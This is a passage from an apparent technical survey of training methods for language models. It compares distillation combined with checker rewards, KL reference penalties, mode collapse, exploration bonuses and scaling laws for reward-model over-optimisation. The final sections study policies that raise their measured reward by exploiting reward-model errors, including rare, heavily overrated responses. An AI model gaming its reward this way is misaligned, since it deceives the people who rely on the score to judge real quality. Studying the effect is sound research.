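If the token with a probability of 0.4 under the student and 0.1 under the teacher has only one alternative, the differences are −0.3 and +0.3, their average under the student is 0.06, and g is −0.3 − 0.06 = −0.36. Subtracting the average matters because the same sampled token can be a good or a bad choice depending on the alternatives. In one of Chen and Pang's examples, two teachers give a sampled token the same probability, slightly below the student's. g is negative for the teacher that gives the student's most likely token more probability than the student does. It is positive for the other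 teacher, which gives that token less probability than the student does and gives an unlikely token more.

Unlike a log-ratio, g is bounded between −0.5 and 2. It approaches zero as the student becomes certain of a token. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter student assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to 61% of the tokens it sampled, and these tokens received under 1% of the teacher's guidance. More than half the guidance went to the 12% of tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, where the student had real alternatives.

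Chen and Pang added the method to GRPO and REINFORCE++ for two students. In every case, it improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, averaged over three runs. With REINFORCE++, the smaller student's accuracy rose from 25.7% to 29.3%, compared with 28.4% for distillation followed by reward. Accuracy was 28.0% when the log-ratio replaced the probability difference, with the same two averages subtracted and extreme values clipped. The method has a weight, λ, to tune, but values of 5, 10 and 20 gave 28.8%, 29.3% and 29.3%, though results varied much more between runs at 20.

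An extension called Co-RA trains a small adapter on the teacher using the student's responses and the checker's results for them. This added another 1.0 to 1.5 points to the students' accuracy. The adapted teachers scored 0.8 to 2.3 points lower than the original teacher on the same benchmarks, even though each was better at guiding the student it was adapted for. This fits the intervention study's finding that a stronger model's choices need not suit the student.

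### Measuring whether the teacher's direction pays

The methods so far take the sign or the average of the update from the checker. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (VOPD), by Shi and colleagues, instead measures how well the teacher's probabilities predict success on each prompt and adjusts the teacher's influence accordingly. It samples four responses from the student and adds up the teacher's implicit reward over each one, measured against the student's starting model. It then calculates the correlation c between these totals and the checker's rewards.

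Suppose the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the implicit rewards are 30, 10, 20 and −20. The correlation is 0.53. The student's target for each token is then proportional to

teacher^(1 + λc) × starting model^(−λc)

With λ = 0.25, the exponent is 1.13 on the teacher's probability and −0.13 on the starting model's. A token with probability 0.6 under the teacher and 0.2 under the starting model has its teacher probability multiplied by 1.16 before rescaling. The student moves further from the starting model than the teacher does where the teacher's totals predict success, and less far where they predict failure.

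On eight mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 66.4% with VOPD, compared with 64.7% with ordinary distillation and 65.3% with a fixed overshoot. Qwen3-1.7B scored 53.3% with VOPD, 50.9% with ordinary distillation and 52.3% with a fixed overshoot. Adapting to the checker therefore raised the score by about one point over the fixed overshoot for both models.

It is uncertain how much of that point comes from detecting real disagreement. In about 65% of groups, the rewards were uniform, so no correlation could be computed and the program used the fixed overshoot. In the remaining groups, a correlation from four responses is very noisy. If the two rewards were unrelated, its standard deviation would still be 0.58. Doubling the group size to eight reduces that to 0.38, but it left AIME 2024 accuracy almost unchanged and raised AIME 2025 accuracy by less than a point. The correction is also mild,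 since even at a correlation of −1 the target is three-quarters of the way from the starting model to the teacher.

Sabbaghi and colleagues instead judge each of the teacher's tokens separately. Their Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation (AOPD) maximises the average, over the teacher's token probabilities, of

advantage for this student × ln(student's probability)

A token counts for more if it raises the student's own chance of success, and counts against the update if it lowers it. Measuring those advantages directly would require new responses from every alternative token. AOPD estimates them from the responses the student has already written, by maximising at each position

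(R − b) × [w × ln π(sampled token) − Σ teacher's probability × ln π(token)]

Here R is the response's reward, b is the mean reward of the other responses to the prompt, and w is the teacher's probability for the sampled token divided by the student's, capped at 4. Over many samples, weighting by w turns an average over the student's tokens into one over the teacher's, so the first term measures how well responses do when the teacher picks the token. The second term subtracts the reward the student would have earned anyway. If the response succeeds, the update raises the probability of the sampled token, especially if the teacher also finds it likely, and lowers the probability of the teacher's alternatives, while a failed response reverses these changes.

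To first order, the teacher's contribution to the student's reward is then an average of squared advantages, which cannot be negative. In the task with two routes, AOPD steers the student away from the difficult route and avoids the dip. But it would do so even if the difficult route would eventually earn more reward than the safe one, until the student had learned to finish the difficult route on the few occasions it went there.

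With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the teacher, AOPD raised Qwen3-1.7B to 35.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 32.6% for the better form of distillation. In coding, it was best on HumanEval but slightly behind distillation on a test covering seven programming languages. The gains were larger in self-distillation, where Qwen3-8B scored 52.1% on AIME 2024 with AOPD, compared with 41.7% with ordinary self-distillation and 30.6% with GRPO. AOPD also beat both on two sets of medical questions. It failed most clearly in biology, where it lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score from 36% to 32% while ordinary self-distillation raised it to 44%, though that test had only 50 questions.

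### One pair of tokens under each method

The differences are easiest to see on the two tokens from the start of this section. Suppose they make up a whole response, and each had one alternative. The first had a probability of 0.4 under the student and 0.1 under the teacher, and the second 0.2 and 0.6. The table gives the strength with which each method pushes the two tokens up or down, for an advantage of +1 or −1 and with no clipping in Distilled RL:

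| Method | Correct: first token | Correct: second token | Wrong: first token | Wrong: second token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum, β = 1 | −0.39 | +2.10 | −2.39 | +0.10 |
| OPDVR | 0 | +1.10 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Distilled RL | +0.29 | +3.46 | −1 | −1 |
| RLSD, first update | +0.90 | +1.10 | −1.10 | −0.90 |
| Residual Advantage, λ = 10 | −4 | +6 | −6 | +4 |
| AOPD | +0.75 | +2.50 | −0.75 | −2.50 |

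(Residual Advantage looks extreme here because both tokens are uncertain. In a real response most tokens are near-certain and receive almost no guidance.)

All the methods favour the second token in a correct response, but in a wrong one the push on it ranges from +4 to −2.5. AOPD penalises the token most heavily because the student tried what the teacher recommends and failed, which is evidence that the recommendation doesn't work for this student. Wang and colleagues reject that reasoning, and their ablation seems to support them, since extending the teacher's weights to failed responses lowered performance by 6 to 9 points.

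Yet that losing variant is close to AOPD. Apart from clipping and normalisation, its average update equals the first of AOPD's two terms. It lacks the second, which raises the probability of the teacher's alternatives to the sampled token in failed responses. Its absence may explain why similar updates helped in one paper and hurt in the other, but neither paper tests the other's version.

### Comparing results, assumptions and costs

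Each method performed best on average in the paper that proposed it:

| Method | Student | Reward alone | Distillation alone | New method | Measured on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPDVR | Qwen3-4B | Not compared | 47.8% | 49.1% | Six mathematics sets |
| AOPD | Qwen3-1.7B | 22.3% | 32.6% | 35.0% | AIME 2024 |
| Residual Advantage with GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.5% | 27.5% | 29.9% | Three mathematics sets |
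| VOPD | Qwen3-4B | Not compared | 64.7% | 66.4% | Eight mathematics sets |
| Distilled RL | Qwen3-4B | 57.4% | 56.0% | 59.0% | Ten mathematics sets |
| RLSD | Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.9% | 52.5% | 56.2% | Five sets with images |

The combined methods mostly beat distillation by one to four points, and their leads shrink when a rival group runs them. Lin and colleagues included two of the other methods as baselines. In their experiments, Distilled RL beat distillation by only 0.3 points, compared with 3.0 in Wang and colleagues' own experiments on the same student, although the teachers differed. RLSD scored 44.8%, three points below distillation. However, RLSD is meant for a teacher that is the student with the answer in its prompt, and the teacher's influence fades so early that RLSD should finish close to GRPO.

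The methods also differ in what they do when every response to a prompt fails, which matters most for a student that is still weak:

| Method | What it assumes | When every response fails | Cost beyond reinforcement learning | Settings to choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPDVR | Tokens in correct responses deserve no penalty | Lowers tokens the student overuses | Teacher's probability for each sampled token | None |
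| AOPD | The student sometimes samples the teacher's tokens | No update | Teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Cap on w (4) |
| Residual Advantage | The teacher can tell which steps deserve credit | Redistributes around the reward's mean | Teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary | λ (10) |
| VOPD | The teacher's log-ratios track success within a group | Distils with a fixed overshoot | Teacher and a frozen starting model | λ (0.25) |
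| Distilled RL | The teacher is informative only on successes | No update | Teacher's probability for each sampled token | Clipping range |
| RLSD | Knowing the answer reveals the decisive tokens | No update | One more pass of the student; no outside teacher | λ, its decay, clipping range, refresh interval |

AOPD, Distilled RL and RLSD all rely on group comparisons, so they help no more than GRPO on problems the student never solves. VOPD or an initial phase of plain distillation suits a student stuck on such problems better. For a student that already produces a mixture of right and wrong answers, OPDVR is the easiest to try, since it changes one line of ordinary distillation and adds no weight to tune. Residual Advantage is the most carefully tested, with three runs per setting and a sweep of its weight, but it needs more memory to store or compute full-vocabulary probabilities.

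Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Every student was a Qwen model or a descendant of one, and no student or teacher had more than 8 billion parameters. All six papers also used automatic checkers, which are nearly always right about a final answer, so it made sense to favor the checker when it disagreed with the teacher. With a learned reward model, the gate and the multipliers would still favor the reward, even though it may be less reliable than the teacher.

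## What the balance does to exploration and exploitation

A policy that always gives the same correct answer gets as much reward from a checker as one that spreads its attempts over ten correct answers, but the second policy has more approaches to try when training reaches harder problems. The balance between reward and divergence influences which policy training produces, though the reference penalty does less to preserve variety than people often assume.

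### Equal rewards keep the reference model's odds

At the optimum, two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model. If A and C in the three-response example were both correct, A would stay 14 times as likely as C at every β. C overtakes A only if its reward is higher by more than β × ln 14, which is 0.26 at β = 0.1 and 0.0026 at β = 0.001. With a small β, a trivial difference in reward therefore determines which response dominates.

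GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that a policy can lose variety by solving its objective correctly. In one simulation, two good answers earned 0.75 and 1, and the better one was 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. By the formula, as β decreases, the policy should switch from favoring the more common answer to favoring the better one at β = 0.25 ÷ ln 6.7, or about 0.13. The trained policy switched somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

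They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

This collapse is more complete than the formula predicts, because the optimum would keep some 2s. The path of training probably explains the difference. Suppose two correct responses start at 28% and 2%, a wrong one has the other 70%, and each has its own logit. The average policy-gradient update to a logit is proportional to the response's probability times its advantage, so the more common correct response initially gets an update 14 times as large as the rarer one's. Without a penalty, following the exact gradient widens their odds from 14:1 to about 60:1 when the success rate reaches 90%, and to about 200:1 at 99%. A penalty would eventually restore the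 original odds, but with a small β the run may end long before then.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum of the penalized objective never has a lower success rate than the reference model on any prompt, so its pass@k cannot be lower either. If pass@k falls during training, the cause must be the path that optimization takes, the limited number of samples, or the parameters that prompts share.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response that has one under the reference model. That probability could be one in a billion, which is too low for the response to appear in any practical number of samples.

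### Changing what the policy aims for

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every response that scores above a chosen threshold. Among those good responses in a batch, the program finds the one the reference model considers likeliest, z, and gives each good response y the reward

r(z) + β × ln(π_ref(z) ÷ π_ref(y))

The bonus exactly offsets the reference model's preference, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. At β = 0.1, the response that is 14 times rarer gets an extra 0.26.

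In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often without losing accuracy. On open-ended chat prompts, GX-Chen and colleagues scored the results with a second reward model not used in training. MARA scored 1.45 with a reverse-KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward-KL penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.1. MARA averaged 4.1 distinct kinds of answer with reverse KL and 4.6 with forward KL, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the untrained model. Only the forward-KL gains are clearly larger than the noise.

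MARA works best with short answers and reliable rewards. Two correct 4,000-token solutions can easily differ by 200 nats under the reference model, and at β = 0.01 that difference produces a bonus of 2, twice the usual reward for a correct answer. The bonus also removes the penalty's protection against strange text that a reward model mistakenly scores above the threshold.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to reward maximisation itself and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. The reward for an outcome with a probability of 1% is then multiplied by 100, so a few rare samples could dominate an update.

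A third approach rewards the policy for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the optimum for pass@k with a KL penalty. It has the same form as the ordinary optimum, but each prompt gets its own weight:

β for the prompt = β ÷ (k × (1 − p)^(k−1))

where p is the success rate at the optimum. Solving this for β = 0.25 gives:

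| Reference model's success rate | Optimum for one attempt | Optimum for pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 5% | 22% |
| 5% | 74% | 32% |
| 70% | 99% | 70% |

The ordinary objective gives the same weight to a rise in accuracy from 90% to 100% as to one from 0% to 10%, although the first is usually much easier because the model can already solve the problem. The pass@8 objective leaves the easy prompt almost unchanged and pushes harder for improvement on the hardest one. Single-attempt accuracy on the other two prompts is lower as a result.

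The pass@k optimum shifts effort between prompts but still preserves the reference model's odds between two correct responses to the same prompt. MARA instead changes how probability is divided between answers.

Matrenok and colleagues estimate each prompt's success rate once, from samples of the reference model, and then run an existing algorithm with the adjusted weights or rewards. On mathematics and code, this matched a method that optimises pass@k directly, with far fewer generated responses. Success rates are still hard to estimate for the hardest prompts, because measuring a rate of one in a thousand takes several thousand samples.

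### Whether to drop the reference penalty

One argument for dropping the penalty on checkable tasks is that a good reasoning model has to move far from its starting model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that this happens when a policy learns to write long chains of reasoning, and calls the penalty unnecessary. A final-answer checker also removes the main reason for the penalty in RLHF, which is to keep a learned reward model reliable. Finally, under the formula, any useful penalty strongly discourages the policy from adopting a correct approach that the reference model almost never takes.

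*DAPO* instead preserves entropy by raising the limit on how much a token's probability can grow. PPO and GRPO normally stop rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has grown by 20% since the batch was generated, so a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit. *DAPO* raises the limit to 28%, a change called clip-higher. This gives rare tokens more room to grow, and it stopped entropy from collapsing. *DLER* (2025) found that the tokens affected by the limit are often uncertain ones that begin a new step of reasoning. With a higher limit, entropy recovered after an initial drop.

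The complete method took Qwen2.5-32B to 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for plain GRPO:

| Cumulative change | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Clip-higher | 38% |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | 41% |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| Replace prompts whose responses all pass or all fail | 50% |

None of these rows tests the penalty, so the 20-point gain is not evidence for removing it. Better evidence comes from Ackermann and colleagues' small GSM8K model, which scored 8 points higher without a penalty, and from Shah and colleagues' runs, where scores generally rose as β fell.

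In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), the NVIDIA group behind ProRL, defend keeping the penalty. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following, with β = 0.0001 and occasional reference resets. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding. In a separate comparison, entropy fell sharply and stayed low under GRPO without a penalty, and adding the penalty slowed the fall. A higher sampling temperature only delayed the collapse. They argue that when entropy is low, GRPO compares nearly identical responses, so a run that explores too little early on cannot keep improving.

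At that β, one unit of advantage offsets 10,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty barely restricts what the policy can learn and only pulls it slightly but steadily toward the reference model. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a similar result on questions about scene layout, where training easily collapsed without a penalty and β = 0.0001 fixed the problem.

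The penalty is one of several ways to preserve entropy. In NVIDIA's comparison, clip-higher and an adaptive entropy bonus also prevented the worst of the entropy collapse, and the final recipe combined clip-higher with the penalty. More entropy is not always better, though. In *Scaling Up RL*, a tighter limit on how far a bad token's probability can fall also raised entropy, but without improving learning.

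Much of the disagreement comes from the different kinds of model the two groups started with. *DAPO* started with a base model that had to develop long reasoning almost from scratch, while NVIDIA started with a model that already reasoned well. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that the argument for removing the penalty applies mostly to base models.

*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model to write database queries, lowers the penalty weight β from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to zero. This keeps the penalty in place while entropy matters most and removes it before it can limit the final policy. But the penalty can't make up for a reward that itself favours certainty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards based on the model's own confidence and found that β = 0.005 delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it or improve final accuracy much.

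If the checker is reliable, a sensible first run for a base model uses clip-higher and no penalty. For a model that is already capable at reasoning and will be trained in a long run, it uses clip-higher and a penalty with β = 0.0001. The penalty needs few extra resources except memory, so a short comparison of the two settings is better than relying on either paper.

### How a teacher widens the search

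Neither side of that dispute helps much with problems the policy almost never solves. In *ReToolSQL*, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.7%, but pass@16 only from 76.9% to 77.2%. Training on verified solutions instead raised accuracy to 72.7% and pass@16 to 81.3%. The model wrote these solutions with the correct query in its prompt, for questions it had failed in all 16 attempts. The training set also included its own successes on easier questions. Reinforcement learning after this training raised accuracy to 74.3% and left pass@16 at 81.9%.

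A teacher can have the same effect during on-policy training by making correct responses likely enough to sample. For example, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 5% raises the share of 16-response groups with at least one correct response from 2% to 56%. In *When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (2026), all responses in 41.3% of groups received the same reward before training began, so only the teacher could provide a signal for ranking responses to those prompts.

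Chen and Pang's pass@8 scores, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and three runs, show the effect when teacher and reward act together:

| Training | 1.7B student | 4B student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reward alone (REINFORCE++) | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| Distillation alone | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| Reward with Residual Advantage | 45.2% | 53.0% |
| Reward with Co-RA | 46.4% | 50.8% |

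For the 4B student, the reward alone raised single-attempt accuracy by 12.6 points but pass@8 by only 2.8. Residual Advantage raised pass@8 by a further 6.3 points. Co-RA, which adapts the teacher to the checker's results, raised accuracy further but lowered the larger student's pass@8, so the most accurate policy did not have the widest coverage.

As the number of attempts rose from 8 to 512, the smaller student's lead over its untrained version shrank from 7.6 to 6.6 points with the reward alone but grew from 13.4 to 16.9 points with Residual Advantage. If Residual Advantage had only made familiar solutions more frequent, the untrained model should have caught up with more attempts.

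Chen and Pang pushed the student harder toward the teacher by adding direct training on the teacher's top token to Residual Advantage, and pass@8 fell by 3.4 to 3.9 points. They suspect that the added training crowds out the student's own exploration, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

### When distillation causes the collapse

Distillation alone can also narrow a policy. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the very large negative log-ratios of a few sampled tokens to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. A token's contribution to the update is roughly proportional to the square of its log-ratio, so one token at −12 contributes about 145 times as much as 99 tokens at 0.1 combined. In the paper's mathematics runs, the lowest 1% of log-ratios accounted for 96% of the update by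 a similar measure.

Those tokens may be the awkward start of a correct answer, and suppressing them also removes whatever would have followed. Ko and colleagues measured this by saving responses from the original student and tracking how likely they were under later versions. After ten updates, the average log-probability per token had fallen from −1.58 to −2.55, making a typical token about 38% as likely as before, and entropy had collapsed. Any successful training lowers the probability of old mistakes, so the fall alone doesn't prove harm, but such a large change in ten updates leaves little time to find out which responses were worth keeping.

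Their method, REOPOLD, sets a floor of ln λ ÷ (1 − λ) on the log-ratio, which is −2.6 for λ = 0.1. In the first phase it ignores tokens below the floor. In the second it trains only on the positions where the student is most uncertain, and counts any log-ratio below the floor as equal to it. These are average scores for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as teacher | Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning as teacher |
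| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Ordinary distillation | 54.4% | 35.1% |
| REOPOLD | 57.1% | 47.0% |

Phi-4 comes from a different model family than the student and uses a different vocabulary, so Ko and colleagues aligned the two models' text. With Phi-4 as the teacher, ordinary distillation left the student worse than it was before training, while REOPOLD improved it slightly. In visual reasoning, the first phase raised both single-attempt accuracy and pass@32, and the second phase raised single-attempt accuracy further while keeping the gain in pass@32.

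These results are compatible with Chen and Pang's finding that distillation raised pass@8. Their distillation compared the whole vocabulary at each position instead of relying on one noisy token, and their students were base models with much more room to improve.

### Mixing the two models while sampling

A teacher can also influence which responses the student learns from, rather than how the loss scores them. Zhang, Hans and colleagues (2026) generate each response by blending the teacher's and student's logits at every token, and reduce the teacher's share as training proceeds. They argue that sampling only from the teacher would amount to supervised fine-tuning with an added reward, and that a student sampling only from itself makes no progress on problems where all its attempts fail.

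Suppose the right next token has a probability of 0.01 under the student and 0.60 under the teacher, with only one alternative. An equal geometric blend of the two gives it 0.11. Since the blend picks the token more often than the student would, the program corrects for this by multiplying the token's update by 0.01 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.09. Out of 100 attempts, the student learns from about 11 successes at a weight of 0.09 instead of 1 at full weight. The average update is the same, but the student sees successes much more regularly. Over a long response, the exact weight is a product of many such ratios, which brings back the problems with stale samples.

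*Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a method that intervenes less often. The student proposes each token, and the program replaces it with the teacher's top choice if it is not among the teacher's K most likely tokens. At each position, the sampling distribution differs from the student's by exactly the probability the student assigns to rejected tokens. If that probability is 2%, a 1,000-token response contains about 20 replacements. At K = 1, every token is the teacher's top choice.

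*PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) inserts the teacher's corrections into the student's responses. The student still has to learn to write the inserted text unaided, so the method adds a KL loss on those segments alongside the reward. In the paper's experiments, using either the corrections or the loss alone could fall short.

All these methods cost more than adding a teacher to the loss, because the teacher has to run while the student is writing.

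### Exploration bonuses and regret bounds

In online RLHF, people or an AI judge compare new responses during training, so the estimated reward improves only for the kinds of response the policy produces. The KL penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to responses, so it doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimated reward. If a few early comparisons underrate a good kind of response, the policy produces less of it, which leaves fewer comparisons to correct the error, and the error can persist.

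An optimism bonus addresses this by treating responses of uncertain quality as if they were good. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO; Xie et al., 2024) adds such a bonus to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The bonus moves probability away from responses the model already produces, which implicitly assumes that the alternatives are good.

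Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on the comparisons already collected. They represent each pair of responses by a vector ψ, derived from the model's internal activations, and compute

V = λI + sum of ψψᵀ over past comparisons

bonus = γ × √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant and γ sets the bonus's size. In one dimension, with λ = γ = 1, a kind of difference that nobody has compared gets a bonus of 1, and after 99 comparisons it gets 0.1. Suppose an untested response seems worse than its rival by 0.5, which implies a 38% chance of winning. Adding the bonus of 1 raises that to 62%, so the policy has a reason to try it. As comparisons accumulate, the bonus fades and the evidence decides.

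For speed, the practical version applies the bonus only to stored responses. The bonus can keep the policy from abandoning a rare response too soon, but it cannot introduce one that the policy has never sampled.

Theorists measure exploration by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds of training. A KL penalty allows a much tighter bound on regret. If the reward estimate has a small error, the loss in the penalised objective is roughly the variance of that error divided by 2β, so halving the error quarters the loss. Errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, which makes the loss in round t proportional to 1/t. The total loss then grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds and comes to about 10 units after 10,000 rounds. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, in which case the total grows with the square root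 of the number of rounds and comes to about 200 units.

*An RL View of OPD* proves a logarithmic bound of this kind for an idealised form of distillation. The proof assumes that the candidate reward functions include the true one, and that the learner can find the most favourable candidate consistent with its data. Zhang, Tang and colleagues measure regret in win rates against the best policy and assume that the reward is linear in known features. Their data-dependent guarantee also assumes a diversity condition, that the sampled comparisons cover every direction of the feature space in every round, which is part of what exploration is supposed to achieve.

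Low regret also doesn't guarantee that training finds excellent responses. The logarithmic bounds measure regret against the best policy under the penalty. If the reference model almost never produces an excellent response, that policy may almost never produce it either, so missing it adds little to the regret. These bounds also weaken as β falls, because dividing by a smaller β magnifies the effect of every error.

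Searching over all plausible reward functions is impractical for a language model, so *An RL View of OPD* instead uses an entropy bonus and a squared difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities. Across three teacher–student pairs and six mathematics benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy by 1.6 points and pass@16 by 1.9 points over earlier distillation methods. Its advantage grew as the number of attempts rose to 64.

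## How far the penalty protects against over-optimisation

The usual case for the reference penalty is that it keeps a policy near the text on which a learned reward is most reliable. Pushing a policy toward high scores can go wrong in two ways, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). One is noise. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then on average

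true gain = measured gain × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + noise variance)

If the noise has half the variance of the quality, two-thirds of every measured gain is a real gain in quality. Noise of this kind reduces the real gain but never makes it negative.

The other problem is that the reward model may misjudge text unlike its training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps, so the policy's score can rise while its real quality falls. The reference penalty is meant to address this second problem.

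### Over-optimisation curves

Tracking true quality through many training runs would take too many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a synthetic setup with GPT-3 models. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against them and recorded both the small-model and gold scores. They used PPO, mostly without a reference penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest small-model score.

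The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here, *a* sets the early rate of improvement and *b* sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset it. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. The best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to about 6 nats, and it also predicted the results at 10 nats.

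The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). At half or twice the peak's KL, the policy still has at least 92% of the maximum gain, but at 7.4 times the peak's KL it has none. A team can therefore stop slightly late and keep most of the gain, but it risks losing all of it if it never checks true quality.

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight β on the reference penalty. Whatever the value of β, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger β made the gold score level off sooner, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given KL, the penalty raised the small reward model's score without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between measured and true reward. They warn that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on how far each batch can move the policy seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit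 reference penalty did.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits well for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Correcting the objective for response length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

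The comparison with early stopping has less support from later work. When Ackermann and colleagues trained on AlpacaFarm, they stopped every run early according to its win rate in training. A 3-billion-parameter policy still won 52.8% of comparisons with a KL penalty and only 44.2% without one. The penalty may have mattered more here because their algorithm made a single update per batch and so had no equivalent of PPO's built-in limit.

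Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for an idealised case in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution:

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of N responses has a reward about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. A KL budget of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K responses, while M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the data cannot guide further divergence once K exceeds about ln(pM). Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 more nats.

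Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true gain grew in proportion to √(ln M), apart from a constant, and the fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Plain ln M fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so their rule is a better guide to how slowly a KL budget should grow than to its size in nats.

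### When rare responses have huge errors

KL measures how far probabilities have moved, not how wrong the reward is where they have moved to. Suppose the reference model writes a certain worthless response once in a million attempts and the reward model overrates it by 10,000. If the policy writes it once in a thousand attempts, the average measured reward rises by 10. The KL is

0.001 × ln(0.001 ÷ 0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 ÷ 0.999999) = 0.0059 nats

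Even at β = 1, the penalty is less than a thousandth of the gain. In the other 999 attempts, the policy behaves as before, so its real quality has hardly changed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to prevent over-optimisation when the errors in the measured reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high measured reward and a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero, but no more real quality than the reference model. With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence guarantees a small change in average error.

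The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the average measured reward by 10 through errors of a given size. The reference model produces errors of at least t with probability t^(−1.5) in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Size of error used | How often the policy must produce it | KL, heavy-tailed errors | KL, light-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 0.37 nats | 9.7 nats |
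| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.0059 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00008 nats | 10.0 nats |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain reward with the least divergence from the reference model by producing larger errors less often. With light tails, larger errors are so rare under the reference model that the divergence stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's real quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

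The reward models tested looked mostly light-tailed. One test searched for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, would overrate. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of divergence from the reference model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about ordinary reward models, but they cover only two, and the search could have missed larger errors.

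A policy also has to sample an extreme response before training can reinforce it, and a one-in-a-million response may never appear. GRPO adds some protection because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16, no response can have an advantage above √15, or about 3.9, whether the error in its reward is 100 or 10,000. Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail.

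### A reference model that only predicts people

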